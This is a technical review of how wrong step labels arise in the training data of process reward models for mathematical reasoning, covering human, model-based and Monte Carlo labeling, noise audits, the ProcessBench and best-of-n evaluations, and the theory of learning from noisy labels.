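# How wrong step labels affect process reward models

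## What process reward models learn from and how they are tested

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a written solution, and scores each step for correctness. Most are language models with a small scoring layer in place of the part that predicts the next word. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers to the same problem and to train models that reason in steps. Nearly all the research is on mathematics, where a program can check a final answer without anyone reading the working.

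A PRM learns from solutions in which the steps carry marks, correct or incorrect. These marks are the step labels. A specimen comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, a collection of model-written solutions in which experts located the errors. The problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model answered, in condensed form:

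1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.
5. So n = 28.

Step 3 is wrong. Symmetry about 180° gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which leads to the right answer, 152. An outcome reward model (ORM), the older alternative to a PRM, learns only from whether the final answer is correct. This solution is marked wrong because it gives 28 instead of 152, and the ORM has to infer where the error is from many such failures. The PRM's training data label steps 1 and 2 as correct and step 3 as wrong.

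Steps 4 and 5 are hard to label. Step 4 is true, since cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°, but it uses a value that should not be there. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of anything after the first error as ambiguous. Most of the field follows a first-error convention, in which steps before the first mistake count as correct and the mistake itself as incorrect. Some researchers label all the remaining steps incorrect, while others drop them. A ten-step solution with its first error at step 3 therefore contributes eight incorrect labels if the later steps are kept, and one if they are dropped.

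If they stay in, the label describes the steps so far more than any one step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines the label as belonging to the prefix, meaning the problem plus every step up to a given point. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too.

### Where the idea came from

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) is the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision. It uses GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Every step before it was labeled "correct" and the rest "incorrect". After cleaning, the team had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of reward model performed almost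 equally. When a reward model chose among 96 sampled solutions, the final answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with the process reward model (PRM) and 14.8% with the outcome reward model (ORM). Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger base model, harder competition problems (the MATH dataset) and far more labels. Their PRM, choosing among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and it beat the outcome model at every number of samples. They attributed the earlier near-tie to the small amount of step supervision. They also released about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions as PRM800K, and much later work trains on that dataset or uses it for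 comparison.

Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end correctly, because Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed their labelers convincing wrong answers. Yet 73.1% of its steps are correct, because the researchers stopped labeling each solution at the first wrong step.

### People, prompted models and Monte Carlo labeling

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) divides methods of making training data into human annotation, automated supervision and mixtures of the two. Automated supervision covers two different procedures, so it makes more sense to count three sources.

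Step labels from people are expensive. Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers the correct final answer but no reference solution, to avoid pushing them toward one method. The labelers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and advanced the solution, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but did not advance the solution, and negative otherwise. Before the main phase, each labeler had to agree with the researchers' own marks on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. That is a fairly low bar, and it leaves room for the mistakes that audits of the resulting dataset, PRM800K, have looked for. A yes-or-no model has no neutral category, so Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when training on these labels. Zheng and colleagues did the same when they trained their own PRM on the dataset.

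A prompted language model can do the same job. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter general model check 860,000 solutions. They prompted it to analyze each paragraph in turn, and to stop and answer "Incorrect" at the first one that contained an error. This method is much cheaper than human labor and judges the step itself, but any error the labeling model misses goes into the training data as correct.

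Monte Carlo labeling involves no judgment of the step at all, only a known final answer. Take the solution up to step t, let a language model (the completer) finish it K times, and check how many of the finished solutions reach the right answer. Write a_k for the answer of continuation k and a* for the known answer, and let the indicator 𝟙 equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the success rate:

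$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

The hard label is 1 if any continuation at all succeeds:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed both versions in *Math-Shepherd*. They used a 7-billion-parameter completer with K = 8 to label about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human annotators. Eight continuations per step has since become a common choice.

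In the cosine example, suppose six of eight continuations from step 2 end at 152. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1, as they should be. Suppose seven of the eight continuations from step 3 end at 28, while the eighth backtracks because cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, and reaches 152. The soft label is then 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so a false identity enters the training set as a correct step.

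If each of K continuations succeeds independently with probability p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 57% for p = 0.1 and K = 8. This probability is the same for a wrong step that the completer repairs one time in ten and for a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer solves it one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues tried cutoffs from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that stricter cutoffs gave worse results.

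Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this describes a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. The objection seems sound when the aim is to locate mistakes, but it has less force when the aim is only to reach a correct answer. The two usual tests of a PRM correspond to these two aims.

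### The training loss

Whatever the source of the labels, training is mostly plain yes-or-no classification. Let r_t be the PRM's score for step t, between 0 and 1, and y_t the label. The cross-entropy loss for a solution of T steps is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

With a hard label, only one of the two terms is nonzero, so the loss is −log r_t for a step labeled correct and −log(1 − r_t) for a step labeled incorrect. If the PRM gives the false identity in step 3 a reasonably low score of 0.3, the loss is 0.36 with the right label, 0, and 1.20 with the wrong label, 1. Training on the wrong label reduces the loss by raising the score of the false identity. The loss has no upper limit as the score approaches the opposite of the label, so a wrong label affects training most when the model's score for the step is both correct and confident.

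The same formula applies to soft labels, and the loss is lowest when the score equals the label. Zhang and colleagues instead used squared error for soft labels.

Suppose the steps after the first error are dropped, and r_t is the probability that step t is correct given that all earlier steps were. A solution with its first error at step 3 then has the loss −log[r_1 · r_2 · (1 − r_3)], which is the negative log-probability that the first error is at step 3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines training directly as maximizing the probability of the labeled position, with one extra position for "no error". A misplaced label in such data therefore gives the wrong location for the solution's first error.

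### Two tests

Error localization is the task of finding the first wrong step in a solution, or reporting that there is none. The standard benchmark for it is ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from GSM8K to Olympiad level. Up to five annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training labeled each solution, and it was kept only if three of them chose the same location. This rule removed about 30% of solutions, but Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the remaining labels may still be wrong.

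A threshold converts step scores into a prediction of where a solution goes wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a typical rule, which predicts that the error is at the first step scoring below 0.5, or that the solution has no errors if no step scores below 0.5. A prediction that is off by one step counts as wrong.

The headline number is an F1 score, though not the textbook one built from precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, A on solutions that contain an error and B on flawless ones:

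$$F_1 = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

A PRM that locates the error in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of flawless ones has an F1 of 2 × 40 × 90 / 130 = 55.4. This is below the ordinary average of 65 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. A model that marks every step correct has accuracies of 0 and 100, so its F1 is 0. The PRM that Wang and colleagues released has accuracies of 18.0 and 82.0 on the MATH portion, so its F1 there is 29.5. The "average F1" reported in papers is the plain mean of the F1 scores on the benchmark's four problem sets.

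This test is harder to pass on long solutions. A PRM that wrongly flags each correct step 5% of the time, independently, passes a flawless ten-step solution only 60% of the time. Other benchmarks score differently, so their results are not directly comparable. For example, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that PRMBench uses the arithmetic mean of two F1 scores, one for flawed and one for flawless solutions.

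The other test is best-of-n reranking. A generator samples n solutions to a problem, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. The test measures the share of problems with a correct final answer. Since the PRM scores steps and the test ranks whole solutions, the test needs a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are accurate probabilities. Wang and colleagues took the minimum. Most of the PRMs compared in Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use the mean.

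The rules can disagree. Suppose solution A has five steps with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.30, and solution B has five steps that each score 0.80.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.24 | 0.33 | B |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.80 | A |

With the mean, four high step scores can hide one step that the PRM rated as probably wrong. The product is slightly biased against longer solutions. The choice between the product and the minimum may matter little in practice, since Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, Zhang and colleagues found that the score of the last step alone worked better than either. This fits their view that such models make forecasts, since the last forecast already takes the whole solution into account.

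Best-of-n has two limits as a measure of step scoring. First, its range is narrow. In the main best-of-8 test of Zhang and colleagues, a majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2% on average and a perfect chooser would have scored 74.7%, so a PRM can beat the vote by at most 8.5 points. Second, it checks only the final answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contain a wrong step is 3.5% for GSM8K problems and 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems, the highest of any set. A PRM that rightly gives such a solution a low score can lose points for it.

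### Kinds of wrong labels

A missed error is a wrong step labeled correct, such as the false cosine identity with its one lucky continuation. A false alarm is a correct step labeled incorrect, as when a weak completer fails all eight times from a correct second step because it cannot solve the rest of the problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of mislabeling by where Monte Carlo labels put the first error, which is too late when the completer repairs a mistake and too early when it cannot finish from a good start.

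The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. It can be misleadingly low when most steps are correct, even if labelers miss many of the errors. For example, suppose 73% of steps are correct, roughly as in PRM800K. If labelers mark 20% of the incorrect steps as correct and 5% of the correct steps as incorrect, the noise rate is 0.27 × 0.20 + 0.73 × 0.05, or about 9%.

Noise also differs in what it depends on. With random noise, the chance that a label is wrong depends at most on whether the step is correct, not on anything else about its content. An annotator who accidentally picks the wrong label on one step in fifty produces this kind of noise. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the simplest form in its theory, where every label flips with the same probability, but notes that real noise varies from step to step. Random noise can also include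 more missed errors than false alarms, as long as every wrong step is equally likely to be labeled correct.

Systematic noise depends on the content being labeled. If the labeling model treats the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) as correct, it will mark that step correct in every solution where it appears, and no other label in the dataset will contradict it. Errors in Monte Carlo labels are also fairly systematic. Ding and colleagues found that labels that place the error too early are concentrated in problems the completer rarely solves.

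The original papers use "false positive" in different ways. Xie and colleagues use it for a wrong step that earns a reward, which is a missed error, as do Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. Jia and colleagues give the label 1, "positive", to a prefix that contains an error, so a false positive in their scheme would be a false alarm. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for a whole solution with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning. Lightman and colleagues use it for such solutions in one place and for wrong steps that their PRM missed in another.

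## How many step labels are wrong, and in which direction

Nobody has the true labels, so researchers estimate the noise rate by having some steps judged again and counting the disagreements. The second judge may be another annotator, a panel of experts or a stronger language model. Most of these audits are small, and few separate missed errors from false alarms.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues tested the people who labeled PRM800K on problems where the researchers had already marked the steps that a labeler could reasonably call incorrect. Candidates screened on 30 such problems had to agree with the marks at least 75% of the time to be admitted. In each of the main phase's ten rounds, the researchers randomly mixed 10 to 20 more of these problems into the normal work. They removed labelers whose quality slipped too far and wrote teaching material on common mistakes. They don't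 report how often the admitted labelers agreed with the marks, but the average was presumably above 75%.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" collected 1,085,590 step labels and kept about 800,000. The discarded quarter consists of quality-control labels and labels for steps that a labeler could not judge, so it is not a count of wrong labels.

Labelers mostly saw convincing wrong answers, which were probably harder to judge than a random sample, since people may well miss the same errors that a model misses. Labelers had the correct final answer, so they usually knew there was a mistake somewhere. A labeler who overlooked the real mistake would have had a reason to blame a later step.

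*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), in its survey of errors in the automatic checkers used for reinforcement learning, repeats an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. It cites the technical report that introduced the GRPO algorithm. In a passage on future work, that report puts the share at "approximately 20%" despite the well-trained annotators. Its only support is a footnote linking to a comment under issue 12 on the dataset's GitHub page. Ecosyste.ms' public index, *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, lists the issue as "Question about the correctness of step-level rating", closed with three comments.

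The 20% estimate rests on a remark in an online discussion. The report that made it famous doesn't describe the sample or procedure, or separate missed errors from false alarms. It's also unclear what the 20% is a share of. PRM800K has about eleven labels per solution. If 20% of step labels were wrong, the average solution would have about two wrong labels, which seems like a lot for screened labelers who stop at the first mistake. If instead one solution in five had a single wrong label and the rest had none, just under 2% of step labels would be wrong.

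Uesato and colleagues had two annotators label 20% of their solutions and used the overlap to find annotators who often disagreed with the others. They dropped all the data from those annotators, along with problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about 20% of the data. This figure is different from the 20% labeled twice, and it doesn't measure the share of labels that were wrong, because some of the removed labels were surely right and some of the remaining ones are surely wrong.

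The paper's test results are more informative about human disagreement. For each of ten systems, two raters looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions that had a correct final answer. For the system that used the PRM to choose among samples, each rater flagged an average of 3.5% of solutions. Both raters flagged 0.5%, and at least one flagged 6.5%. They therefore agreed on 94% of solutions, but both flagged only one in thirteen of the solutions that either of them flagged.

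Raw agreement looks high here because nearly all the solutions are fine. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two raters would reach by flagging at random at their own usual rates, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If each rater flagged 3.5% of solutions, they would agree on 93.2% of solutions by chance, and kappa would be about 0.11. For the system with the most flawed reasoning, both raters flagged 7.9% of solutions and at least one flagged 31.7%, which gives a kappa of about 0.25. This is low agreement for grade-school problems with a reference solution at hand. The training labels are probably more reliable, because they come from problems the model usually got wrong, where plain mistakes are more common.

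### Monte Carlo labels against human labels

Xie and colleagues used seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family to label the steps of a subset of the PRM800K test data by Monte Carlo, with the hard-label rule, and compared the results with the human labels. The table also includes the accuracy after a correction, in which a language model judge discards any continuation that succeeded by explicitly revising the step in question. F1 here is a score over individual step labels, unlike the ProcessBench score.

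| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy after correction, 7B judge | Accuracy after correction, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math 1.5B, base | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Math 1.5B, instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.691 | 0.706 |
| Math 7B, base | 0.646 | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.684 |
| Math 7B, instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 0.693 | 0.703 |
| General 7B, instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.710 |
| General 14B, instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.678 | 0.684 |
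| General 32B, instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 0.667 | 0.672 |

Between 33.5% and 39% of the Monte Carlo labels differ from the human ones. In the PRM800K training data, 73.1% of steps are correct. If the test subset has a similar mix, marking every step correct would be more accurate than using any of the seven completers, though it would find no errors.

A larger completer doesn't solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter general model produced less accurate labels than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Xie and colleagues found the same weak match with human labels regardless of the number of continuations.

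The correction columns also give some evidence about the direction of the label errors. The correction can only change a "correct" label to "incorrect", so it raises accuracy only where the original label missed an error. For the general 7B model, accuracy rises by ten points with the larger judge, so at least 10% of all steps were missed errors. The true share is probably higher, since the judge must have overlooked some missed errors and may have spoiled some good labels. For the smallest mathematics model, the gain is only 1.4 points, which leaves the direction of its label errors unclear.

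### Why weak completers raise false alarms and strong ones miss errors

How often a hard label is wrong depends on the completer's success rates from correct steps and from wrong steps. A false alarm occurs when all K continuations from a correct step fail, and a missed error occurs when at least one continuation from a wrong step succeeds. The table shows invented rates for two completers on the same hard problem, with K = 8 and independent continuations.

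| Completer | Success from a correct step | Success from a wrong step | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 43% | 8% |
| Strong | 80% | 20% | almost 0 | 83% |

The weak completer can't finish the problem even from a good start, so correct steps get labeled wrong. The strong one finishes easily, but it also corrects or works around a wrong step often enough for one of eight attempts to succeed, so the wrong step gets labeled correct. Both abilities come from the same skill at mathematics, so a better completer makes fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second.

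Sampling more continuations per step also reduces false alarms but misses more errors. With K = 16, the weak completer's false alarms fall from 43% to 19% while its missed errors rise from 8% to 15%, and the strong completer misses 97% of errors. The extra continuations also take a lot of compute. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), a study of PRMs for reasoning that corrects itself, used about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours to run eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps, or about 83 GPU-seconds per step.

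Developers sometimes mix completers in one dataset. Zhang and colleagues generated solutions with models of 7 and 72 billion parameters and labeled each solution with a completer of the corresponding size. By the reasoning above, the mix of missed errors and false alarms should vary with the model that wrote the solution.

### Where the marked error falls

Ding and colleagues measured these effects on ProcessBench, treating the experts' marks as the true positions of the first errors. They used four completers: Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. Each completer continued the solution from every step eight times. The predicted first error was the first step from which all eight continuations failed, and a solution with no such step counted as flawless. Each completer also answered every problem from scratch 16 times. Its solve rate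 on a problem was the share of those answers that were right, which the paper calls self-confidence.

Marks that fall too early are concentrated in problems with a low solve rate. The distribution of marks that fall too late depends on the completer. Late marks from the 7B Qwen model, the stronger of the two completers that the paper compares in detail, cluster in problems it usually solves, because it can repair mistakes there, while those from the 8B Llama model are spread fairly evenly. Exact matches lie mostly in problems with a high solve rate, where the overall share of wrong marks is lower.

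Some flawed solutions have no step labeled wrong. This can happen when the final answer is correct, because the last step leaves little or nothing to continue and its label mostly depends on that answer. Ding and colleagues found that solutions labeled flawless contain an error much less often when the solve rate is at least 75%. That fits ProcessBench, where solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step far more often on Omni-MATH problems than on grade-school ones.

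When a flawed solution does get a mark, and the completer can usually solve the problem, the mark tends to land after the true error. Suppose a continuation from the wrong step succeeds 10% of the time, and the rate falls to 5% at the next step and 2.5% at the one after, because each step that builds on the mistake makes it harder to repair. With eight continuations per step, the mark lands on the true error 43% of the time, one step late 38%, two steps late 16%, and later still 4%. It never lands early in this example, which assumes that the completer always succeeds from the correct steps before the mistake.

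One lucky continuation is enough to push the mark past the true error, while an early mark requires all eight continuations from a correct step to fail. This almost never happens on a problem that the completer usually solves. Ding and colleagues found that marks tended to be late, with fewer at greater distances from the true error, but they only examined problems with a high solve rate.

On problems that the completer rarely solves, the bias is in the opposite direction, and correct steps are often labeled wrong. If a continuation from a correct step succeeds only 10% of the time, as for the weak completer above, four correct steps in a row will all be labeled correct about one time in ten. A developer who labels hard problems with a small model will therefore get many solutions marked wrong near the beginning, even when the early steps are correct.

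When the steps after the marked error are dropped, marking the first error three steps late adds three wrong labels to the training data, because the mistake and the two steps built on it are labeled correct. Marking it three steps early adds one wrong label and discards the steps after the mark.

Late marks should be more common with reasoning models that check and revise their own work. *Beyond the First Error* identifies this as a second source of noise, besides completers that are too weak, because a wrong step gets a good label when later text corrects the mistake. The paper gives no noise rate, but the same mechanism is behind the ten-point gain in the label-quality table, where the completer was an ordinary instruct model. For models trained to backtrack, the share of errors that hard Monte Carlo labels miss could be much higher.

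### Labels from language models, and work outside mathematics

Two audits from 2026 cover step labels in other domains. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) covers question answering with a search engine, where a model alternates between searching, thinking and answering. QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, labeled 109,664 steps in 31,728 solutions as good or bad. The researchers then labeled the steps in 50 solutions using the same criteria, and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. At the dataset's average of 3.5 steps per solution, they checked only about 175 steps, so the margin of error is at least five points either way.

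A separate audit had Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, label 500 steps under the same written rules. It agreed with QwQ-32B on 402 of the 499 steps that had valid labels, or 80.6%, with a kappa of 0.61. Claude was a little stricter, labeling 255 steps as good where QwQ-32B labeled 274. Of the 97 steps they disagreed on, QwQ-32B alone accepted about 58 and Claude alone accepted about 39. If Claude's labels were all correct, QwQ-32B missed about three errors for every two correct steps it rejected.

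The agreement depends heavily on the kind of step:

| Kind of step | Steps audited | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |

Agreement on reasoning steps was 56%, with a kappa of 0.12, where chance alone would have produced about 50%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the question being subjective, since the rules require a thought to contribute something new and useful. They add that the labels that matter most for their purposes are those on which the two models agree. This is a fair defense of their own dataset, where only 0.5% of steps are pure reasoning. It is less reassuring for mathematics, where nearly every step is a reasoning step, although the question there is usually only whether the step is true.

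The other audit, in Gan, Zhang and colleagues' *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), concerns software testing. The models read a faulty program and write a test that exposes the fault, mostly in three steps: analyzing the bug, designing the test and predicting the correct output. The researchers first labeled each step by Monte Carlo with eight continuations. A step counted as good if the success rate after it was at least 0.9 times the rate before it, so the label measures progress more than truth. A large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged the same steps without continuations.

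The two methods gave similar shares of good labels, 55.9% and 53.0%, but they agreed on every step in only 23,100 of 55,200 solutions. Each of the other 32,100 solutions has at least one disagreement, so the methods disagree on at least 19% of the 165,700 steps. Gan and colleagues discarded those 32,100 solutions.

They also made a test set of 150 examples, checked its 450 step labels by hand, and corrected 46 of them (10.2%). The paper doesn't break the corrections down by direction. If the examples had passed the same filter, which seems likely, about one label in ten was wrong even where execution and a strong language model had agreed. The true figure could be higher, since the checkers started from the existing labels and people tend to leave a plausible label alone.

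### Disagreement is not always error

Some of the differences between these audits come from how they define a wrong step. Under the PRM800K instructions, labelers mark a step negative if it contains computations that are not easy to verify, even if the step is correct and reasonable. A labeler who follows them will reject a correct step that hides a long calculation. If a Monte Carlo label accepts the same step, the comparison by Xie and colleagues will count that as a missed error. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake partly by whether the step had to be undone to reach the correct solution. Monte Carlo labeling estimates something similar, so it might agree better with human labels of this kind.

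The reference labels also contain mistakes. Let e be the noise rate of the labels under audit, r that of the reference labels, and d the share of steps on which they differ. When the two sets of mistakes are independent, a difference appears whenever exactly one of the labels is wrong:

$$d = e(1-r) + r(1-e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{d-r}{1-2r}$$

If the human labels in PRM800K are all correct, the Monte Carlo labels compared with them have noise rates of 33.5% to 39%. If 2% of the human labels are wrong, the rates barely change, at about 33% to 39%. If 20% are wrong, the rates fall to between 22.5% and 31.7%. The estimated noise in Monte Carlo labels therefore depends a good deal on whether the 20% figure, which is unsupported, is right.

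Two judges' errors are often not independent, though, particularly when both are language models trained on similar text. If the labeling model and the auditor both accept the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), for example, they agree on steps that use it, and the audit counts those labels as correct. An audit can therefore overestimate the noise rate when the auditor makes mistakes of its own, or underestimate it when the auditor shares the labeler's mistakes. The disagreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which has happened.

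Panels of experts reduce this problem, but ProcessBench's agreement rule limits the comparison by Ding and colleagues to solutions on which people could agree. Training sets are not filtered this way.

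## What wrong labels do to a trained step classifier in theory

Between 10% and nearly 40% of step labels were in dispute, depending on the audit. A PRM trained on labels like these can still rank every step correctly, or it can miss an entire type of mistake. The difference comes mostly from which steps are mislabeled.

### The score that a PRM learns

A step is either correct or not, but a model often can't tell which. For a given step, let q be the share of correct steps among all the steps that the model can't distinguish from it. For a model that knows some trigonometry, q is about 0 for the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and about 1 for cos(−28°) = cos 28°. For a long multiplication that the model can't check, q may be anywhere in between.

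Now add random noise. Labelers mark a wrong step as correct with probability a, the missed-error rate, and a correct step as incorrect with probability b, the false-alarm rate. A step can get the label "correct" because it is correct and escaped a false alarm, which has probability (1 − b)q, or because it is wrong and the labeler missed it, which has probability a(1 − q). The total is

$$s = (1-b)\,q + a\,(1-q) = a + (1-a-b)\,q$$

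Over many such steps, the average cross-entropy loss for a score r is −[s log r + (1 − s) log(1 − r)], which is lowest at r = s. So a PRM trained on unlimited data learns s instead of q. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, it gives 0.9 to a plainly correct step, 0.3 to a plainly wrong one and 0.6 to one that is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Gupta and Joshi use the same formula relating s to q for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, where the factor 1 − a − b is the checker's Youden index, a standard measure of how much better a test does than chance.

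The formula is linear in q and increases with q when a + b is below 1, so a step that is more likely to be correct still gets a higher score despite the wrong labels. When a + b equals 1, all steps get the same score, and when it is above 1, the order reverses.

The cutoff is another matter. A PRM that flags steps scoring below 0.5 is really flagging steps with

$$q < \frac{0.5-a}{1-a-b}$$

Let a be the share of wrong steps labeled correct, b the share of correct steps labeled wrong, and q the probability that a step is correct. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, a PRM that flags scores below 0.5 flags a step only when q is below 0.286. A step that is 60% likely to be wrong scores 0.58 and passes. With a = 0 and b = 0.3, the cutoff for q rises to 0.714, so the PRM flags many steps that are probably correct. If the two rates are equal, the cutoff stays at 0.5.

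Once a reaches 0.5, no step can score below 0.5. The strong completer in the earlier example missed 83% of errors, so a PRM trained on its labels would score plainly wrong steps at 0.83 and correct ones at about 1. Its F1 on ProcessBench under the usual 0.5 cutoff would be 0, although it ranks every wrong step below every correct one. Moving the cutoff to (1 + a − b)/2, here about 0.92, would fully restore its F1.

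*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved a general result that the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best classifier for the true ones only in its threshold. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), on a problem from astronomy, states that a learner can get the scoring function directly from noisy labels, and only the threshold is hard to find. The tradeoff between errors caught and false alarms across all thresholds is therefore the same as with clean labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with first showing this for the area under the tradeoff curve, a common measure of ranking quality.

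Natarajan and colleagues also show how to undo the noise during training when the developer knows a and b. Write L(r, 1) for the ordinary loss on a step labeled correct and L(r, 0) for the loss on one labeled incorrect. For a step labeled correct, they replace the ordinary loss with

$$\tilde{L}(r,1) = \frac{(1-a)\,L(r,1) - b\,L(r,0)}{1-a-b}$$

and the formula for a step labeled incorrect exchanges a with b and 1 with 0. Averaged over the random label mistakes, the new loss equals the loss on the true label. The price is a noisier training signal, because the division by 1 − a − b magnifies every label's effect. Weighting the two kinds of label differently also works, and has the same effect as moving the cutoff. On synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods still classified over 88% of examples correctly.

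Developers rarely know a and b, but they can choose a cutoff using a small set of clean labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* tries different cutoffs on held-out data and keeps the one with the best F1. Tuning compensates for the shift in the cutoff, so the same PRM can look much worse on a benchmark that uses a fixed cutoff of 0.5.

### When labelers miss some kinds of error more than others

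Random noise is an idealization that fits Monte Carlo labels poorly, because those labels depend on what the completer does after the step, as Xie and colleagues point out. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that the formula for s still holds when a and b vary from one example to the next, so each step can have its own rates.

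Suppose labelers miss errors of type k with probability m_k. A plainly wrong step of that type has q = 0, so the PRM learns to score it m_k. With a cutoff of 0.5, the PRM therefore catches that type of error only if labelers catch it more than half the time. Applying this cutoff is equivalent to taking a majority vote of the labels for each kind of step.

The table compares three datasets, each with five equally common types of error and no false alarms. In all three, labelers miss 20% of errors overall. The entry under each type is the fraction of those errors that labelers miss, which is also the score the PRM learns for them. Correct steps score 1.

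| Dataset | Types 1–3 | Type 4 | Type 5 | Errors caught at 0.5 | Errors caught at the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Blind spot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Uneven misses | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 100% |

An audit that reported only the noise rate wouldn't distinguish these datasets. The PRM trained on random misses catches every error, while its labelers miss a fifth. The PRM trained on the blind-spot dataset copies its labelers exactly. If type 5 is the false cosine identity, that PRM scores it like any true identity, and no cutoff can separate them. The PRM trained on uneven misses gives type 5 errors a score of 0.6, so they pass at the usual cutoff, but raising the cutoff to 0.8 catches them.

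Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned this difference into bounds that hold for any learner. They measure how much the noisy labels reveal about a given example by a ratio. With s the chance of the label "correct" and q the true probability, it is

$$\frac{s-0.5}{q-0.5}$$

and they set it to 0 when it is negative, that is, when the majority of labels is wrong. For a plainly wrong step in the random-misses dataset, the ratio is (0.2 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5) = 0.6. More data can make up for any positive ratio. For type 5 errors in the blind-spot dataset the ratio is 0, and no amount of data helps.

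The remaining error depends on how common steps in the blind spot are. If 27% of steps are wrong, roughly as in PRM800K, and a fifth of those are in the blind spot, then 5.4% of all steps have a ratio of 0. The bounds of Zhu and colleagues imply that no method that learns from the noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below half that share, 2.7%. Even reaching 2.7% would require the learner to know where the bad labels are and guess there. Training as if the labels were clean leaves an excess error of up to 5.4%, plus a part that shrinks with more data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is close to the best possible strategy.

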